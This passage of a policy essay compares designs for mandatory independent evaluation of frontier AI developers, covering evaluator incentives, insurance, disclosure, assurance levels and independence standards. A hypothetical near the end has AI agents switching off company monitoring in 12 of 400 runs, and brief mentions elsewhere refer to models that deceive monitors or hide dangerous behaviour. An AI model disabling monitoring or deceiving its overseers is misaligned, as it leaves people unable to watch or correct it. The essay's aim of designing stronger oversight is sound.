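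Regulators could also see fairly quickly whether these inspections were working, because California can count injuries every year and Gujarat can retest its water. An AI law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe would be harder to judge, because years might pass without one even if the inspections were poor.

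## Designs for mandatory evaluation compared

A simple condition, purely for illustration, shows when the hope of more work from a developer would outweigh an evaluator's reasons for candour. The evaluator gains by softening a finding when

r × V > p × L

where V is the value of future fees or access, r is the chance that candour loses them, p is the chance that someone exposes the softened finding, and L is what the evaluator would lose if that happened.

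Suppose V is $5 million, r is 0.4, p is 0.1 and L is $10 million. Reporting the finding candidly then costs the evaluator $2 million on average, while softening it costs $1 million, so an evaluator who cared only about money would soften it.

| Values | Average cost of candour (r × V) | Average cost of softening (p × L) | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
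| r falls to 0.1 | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| p rises to 0.3 | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| r falls to 0.3 and p rises to 0.15 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | Exactly even |

If V and L stay fixed, softening is no longer worthwhile once r drops below 0.2 or p rises above 0.2. A smaller drop in r combined with a smaller rise in p can have the same effect, and the combination in the last row nearly does.

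Nobody has measured these quantities, and most evaluators care about more than money. The condition also leaves out honest mistakes and evaluators who would gain by exaggerating a danger. But it is useful for comparing proposals, because each mainly affects one or two of the four terms.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American plans from legislators, the executive branch and industry. Six basic designs cover most of the debate. Their proposers leave some details open, so parts of this table give the most likely version.

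| Design | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the full evidence | Who publishes | Who can act | Main term it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Verifier and licensing agency | Verifier or developer, with redactions | Government agency | L |
| Levy with assignment | Public body or independent fund | All developers, through the levy | Evaluator and the assigning body | Evaluator | A regulator, if the law names one | r |
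| Industry-wide body | The body, which uses its own testers | Member companies | The body and its public supervisor | The body | The body, under public supervision | r |
| Government examiners | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Examiners and their managers | Government | Government | r |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer and its evaluator | Insurer, if the law requires it | Insurer, by changing or refusing cover | L |
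| Compulsory disclosure | Developer, within rules on independence | Developer or donors | Evaluator | Evaluator | Nobody directly | p |

### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes requiring companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Government would set the safety outcomes, license the private regulators and hold them to those outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. The paper argues that legislatures and government regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Hadfield had a post at OpenAI when the paper appeared and Clark worked at Anthropic, so the idea developed partly inside companies that would be buying the oversight.

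Dean Ball, a policy writer, has a version he calls "private governance", in which developers would opt in. Fathom turned it into model legislation.

Licensing raises L, because a verifier that loses its licence may lose its whole business. But the developer still picks the verifier, so r stays high. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, makes this objection in his essay for AI Frontiers. He adds that to catch lenient verifiers, a government would need expertise and independence, and private verifiers were proposed because it lacks both.

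A small public team could repeat a few audits each year even if it couldn't do all of them, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The team would still need some very skilled people, but far fewer than an agency that evaluated every model itself.

Supporters of licensed verifiers also cite Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the testing. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and earned its authority while it answered to them. He thinks the present arrangement works because an unsafe toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so manufacturers want a test that customers trust. An AI model that attacks another company's computers may not harm its own user, and customers will then put much less pressure on the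 developer.

### A levy and an assigned evaluator

The most direct way to lower r is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators, as the common fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie would do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

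Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run their fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. A public body could assign evaluators instead, as the US Senate once proposed for credit ratings. The levy would then be easier to enforce, since a nonprofit can't compel a company to contribute.

Cost should not prevent mandatory evaluation. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. A single contribution of $10 million, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range for a leading developer, could pay for up to ten such audits.

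The greater danger is that evaluators would depend on the fund. An evaluator that gets all its work from one office has a reason to please that office, and developers would have a reason to influence the office. Koivula and Tlaie make this a little worse by suggesting that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, convene the founders and supply the first money. The fund could limit its own power by publishing its criteria, giving evaluators fixed-length contracts and choosing by lot when several are qualified. In a narrow specialism there may be only one qualified team, so the fund would have to choose that team or nobody. Even then, the developer would no longer decide whether to rehire the team.

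The fund would also need someone to act on what evaluators found. If no regulator had to read their reports, honest reporting would improve only the information available.

### An industry-wide body

Under Demis Hassabis's plan for a body modelled on FINRA, a dissatisfied developer could not switch to another evaluator, so r would be low for any one company.

The companies together would still have a lot of influence, because they would pay for the body and know more about the technology than its staff. They might press for lenient tests, or for tests that suit their own products and burden newer rivals. The condition above considers the developer only as a single customer, so it doesn't address this collective pressure.

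The best answer is to put the body under a public supervisor that approves its rules and can replace its leaders. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for a body that oversees auditors. This nonprofit, modelled on the board that has inspected company auditors since the Enron scandal, would inspect AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the civil service, which matters when the people it oversees can earn so much. It would also have several sources of funding and be designed to be acceptable in more than one country, so that no single government could easily capture it.

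An "auditor of auditors" could be added to most of the six designs. It would be more useful for licensed verifiers than for Hassabis's body, which would do its own testing and mainly need someone to check that testing.

### Government examiners

A developer could not dismiss a government examiner of the kind Chris Hughes proposes, or stop the examiner's pay, so r would be close to zero for fees and access. V would not disappear, though, because an examiner might hope for a much better paid job at the company.

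Governments may struggle to hire enough experts, but it is possible. Brundage and colleagues reported in January that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had far fewer resources. The difference suggests that political will and budgets explain a good part of the shortage of experts.

Officials can also misuse their power, as Sacks fears, or habitually defer to a large and successful company. Courts can restrain misuse if the law limits the grounds on which officials can act. They are less able to correct deference, because companies go to court when they think an examiner was too harsh, but people who think an examiner was too lenient seldom do. Publishing more of the examiners' findings would help.

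The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the UK's AI institute should become an independent technical body but not a regulator. It could then develop tests and support outside assessors, while a different office issued orders. This separation could help researchers and developers keep talking candidly, but the office issuing orders would need enough expertise of its own to understand the findings and defend decisions based on them.

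### Compulsory insurance

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer. The law would require every frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer, using its own experts or an outside evaluator, and set a premium. It could make cover conditional on particular safeguards, monitor the developer during the policy and raise the premium if the risk grew. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which it already knows how to do.

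Developers would still shop around, but an insurer that won business by understating a risk would later pay the claims. If a lenient assessment hid a 10% chance of a $100 million claim, the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million, five times what the evaluator in the opening example lost by being candid. Car insurance works roughly this way. Insurers pay for the harm drivers do to others, and they fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

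Critics ask how anyone could price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was a record of satellite losses, and that pools of insurers covered nuclear reactors after a 1957 law, before any had melted down. An insurer needs a price at which it is willing to provide coverage, and it can charge more where the evidence is poor. A developer could then lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a big new training run or a decision to release open weights would require a new assessment.

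Insurers can start without data, as these precedents show, but they may not want to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to resolve insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. A law requiring developers to buy insurance is of little use if no insurer will sell it at a price a careful developer can afford.

The scheme is weakest against the largest catastrophes. If a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer that can lose at most $10 billion would expect to lose only $10 million a year, and competition would push it to price the risk at about that level, 1% of the expected harm. If the disaster happened, the insurer would go bankrupt and most victims would not be compensated.

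Weil concedes this and proposes several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones. After a catastrophe, every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages, as the operator of every licensed American reactor does after a nuclear accident. The government could cover losses too large for insurers to bear. The American terrorism insurance scheme limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so an AI scheme would need a much higher limit. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses.

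His better argument is that stronger containment, closer monitoring of agents and better protection against theft would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. This is probably true of many safeguards, and the Hugging Face attack was the kind of failure that could matter at either scale. It is less clearly true of safeguards against a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to do great harm, since such a model would cause no small claims first.

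### Compulsory disclosure

The lightest design would legally require a developer to admit a qualified evaluator and let it publish its findings, with redactions only in named categories. It would give nobody a new power to stop a model. Ajeya Cotra's case for open evidence is the closest thing to a detailed plan for this design, though she would eventually want enforceable standards as well.

Publication raises p, because other researchers can catch a conclusion that is milder than the evidence warrants. It also means the evaluator doesn't have to turn a doubtful score into a pass or a fail.

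The obvious weakness of a disclosure law is that a developer may read a damning report and carry on. Defenders can reply that courts, legislators, investors and customers already have ways to act but mostly lack reliable information. This reply is weaker for models that a developer uses only internally. Extensive redactions could also defeat the purpose of disclosure, as they partly did in METR's report on Anthropic, so the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on which redactions it permits.

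### AVERI's assurance levels

Any of these laws would have to specify how thorough an evaluation must be. Brundage, who founded AVERI, and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

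| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | Independence | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some nonpublic information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to systems, plus logs, decision records and interviews | $1 million or more | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods and a range of clients | Deliberate concealment and secret training runs |
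| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and live monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the developer | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Wholly new methods of evasion |

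The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described the two upper levels as not yet feasible, but estimated that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 would be a very light AAL-1 at best. Its work at Anthropic in the autumn examined one subject, automated research, in much more depth, but that alone would not earn a high level, because the level also depends on how much of the company the auditor examines.

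Different laws could use the same scale. A licensing agency could require AAL-2 from the largest developers, an insurer could charge developers less for reaching it, and a disclosure law could make each evaluator state the level it reached. AAL-3 requires funding from a source other than the developer, so licensed verifiers whom developers pay could never get past AAL-2, however good they were. Anyone who thinks frontier AI needs high assurance therefore has to support a different way of paying evaluators.

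Brundage and colleagues do not endorse a particular design. They find little evidence on the alternatives and recommend research, although they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Current laws and bills mostly let developers choose and pay their evaluators. The Decoder reports that AVERI's own $7.5 million in funding came partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but METR would not accept such donations.

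### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The forum launched in December 2025, and its founders include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators must be free to choose their own methods. The standard also addresses disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

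A government could write these conditions into a verifier's licence, a fund could use them to decide who is eligible, and an insurer could require them of the firms it hires. AEF-1 does not specify who should have the power to stop a model, so it is easy to combine with any of the six designs. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the same questions of qualification and independence.

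Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard has "glaring loopholes". He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also considers it lenient about ties to family and friends, and says donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his main example, an evaluator's sister works at the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is still writing the report.

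The job offer fits the incentive condition, since it adds to V while the evaluator is deciding what to write. A revised standard could require evaluators to report such offers and leave the project, and could add a waiting period for recent employees. Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint, that developers can use future access to pressure evaluators, is harder to fix. AEF-1 can't prevent this because the developer controls access and the standard applies to evaluators. Only a law, or a contract that fixes access for several years, could prevent it.

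The loopholes in AEF-1 show what an evaluator could do while complying with the standard. To establish Bak-Coleman's conclusion that the standard covers for evaluations that are clearly captured, someone would still have to find an evaluator who did it.

### One adverse finding under three designs

A hypothetical evaluator examines a developer's internal records six weeks before a launch and finds that AI agents switched off part of the company's monitoring in 12 of 400 sampled runs. Staff noticed only three of these cases. No one was harmed. Managers say the runs used an old configuration and that engineers have since fixed the fault, but the evaluator has not seen the fix.

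Under a system of licensed verifiers, the evaluator's contract with this developer comes up for renewal in the spring. The evaluator could accept the managers' word and write that the company had "strengthened its monitoring during the review". That might be true, but the finding would never reach the licensing agency. If the evaluator reported the figures instead, the agency would receive them but might still be unable to act. Under a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's, 12 harmless incidents would probably not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk, so the launch would go ahead and the subject would be reviewed again at the next audit.

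With compulsory insurance, the evaluator reports to the insurer. Agents that can switch off monitoring might later cause an expensive accident, so the insurer tells the developer to demonstrate the fix within 30 days or lose its cover. The developer can't legally operate without cover, so it has every reason to comply before the launch. This is the quickest result of the three, but the fault might still go unfixed. The insurer might decide that such faults rarely lead to claims and only raise the premium slightly. The developer might also move to another insurer that had never heard of the 12 runs. Other developers would not learn to look for the same fault unless the law made insurers publish such findings.

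A disclosure law would make the figures public, along with the evaluator's statement that it could not confirm the fix. Other companies could search their own records, and customers could ask about the finding before signing a contract. If an agent later caused damage, an injured person could show that the developer had known of the problem. But managers would still decide the launch date. Redaction could also remove most of the finding's force. A summary saying that "agents occasionally interfered with monitoring" would conceal that staff had missed three-quarters of the cases.

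The insurer is most likely to get the fault fixed in time, while publishing the findings helps everyone else most. A legislature could get both benefits by requiring insurers to publish their evaluators' findings under the same limits on redaction.

### Safeguards for any design

Several safeguards would be useful under any of these designs, including having more than one evaluator at each developer. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked for several organisations covering different risks, each with full control over what it writes. Developers should also let these evaluators disclose where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

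If each team had a 60% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one team noticed it would be 84% with two independent teams and 94% with three. The gain would be much smaller if the teams used the same tests and shared assumptions. A second evaluator also makes it riskier for the first to soften a finding. Since experts are scarce, it would be sensible to use two teams for the most important questions and one for the rest.

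Repeat checks are a cheaper way to raise p, the chance that softened findings are exposed. In the opening example, p has to exceed 0.2 before an evaluator does better by being candid. If repeat checks were the only way to expose softened findings and always caught them, an overseer would have to recheck more than one evaluation in five. If they caught only half, it would have to recheck more than two in five. Doubling the penalty would halve these shares, but an evaluator can't lose more than it has, so a small nonprofit is hard to deter with ever larger fines.

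Anyone repeating an evaluation needs the original notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. One arrangement it discusses is escrow, in which a third party holds sensitive notes. A later team could then read them without the developer having had a chance to edit them or the evaluator taking them off-site.

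Rotation addresses a slower problem, which is that people who work together for years tend to give each other the benefit of the doubt. Koivula and Tlaie would move an assessor to another company after a set period, as British rules already require for the auditors of listed companies. A team of six could keep enough experience by replacing two people a year, so that each stayed for three years and four always knew the company. That would help with friendships formed in daily work, but the assessors' employer could still want to keep its contract.

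Limits on moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies would reduce the part of V that comes from a future salary. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let a company's recent employees do narrow technical work on its audit under someone else's direction, but not lead the audit. Under their proposal, lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and other team members would disclose theirs.

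Limits on income from one client are harder to copy. Other professions often question a firm's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. To stay under 15%, an evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or evaluators that also work for other kinds of company. Funding evaluators through a levy would avoid the problem.

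Developers need a way to appeal, since evaluators make mistakes. They should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded beside the findings. Arbitration could settle any remaining disputes, with a deadline so that developers could not use appeals to delay a report indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues also borrow a rule from financial audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. Without that rule, a developer could do better by hiding a problem than by disputing it.

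Findings should also expire. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that one test is never enough, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions its result depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and that the result be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. It is unsettled how large a change should trigger a downgrade. If every change did, a developer that updates its models every few weeks could face a permanent audit.

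A legislature could pass an evaluation law that expires after a set period, perhaps five years, unless a new vote renews it. Before the vote, a public review would cover how many faults evaluators had found, how often a second team disagreed with the first, and how long releases had waited. Expiry would limit the damage from a test that proved useless, or from a threshold that had come to cover companies nobody meant to include. But a fixed expiry date would also give developers a date by which to lobby against the whole law. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting only the power to block releases expire. The duties to admit evaluators and publish their findings would stay in force, since they do less harm if the tests are wrong.
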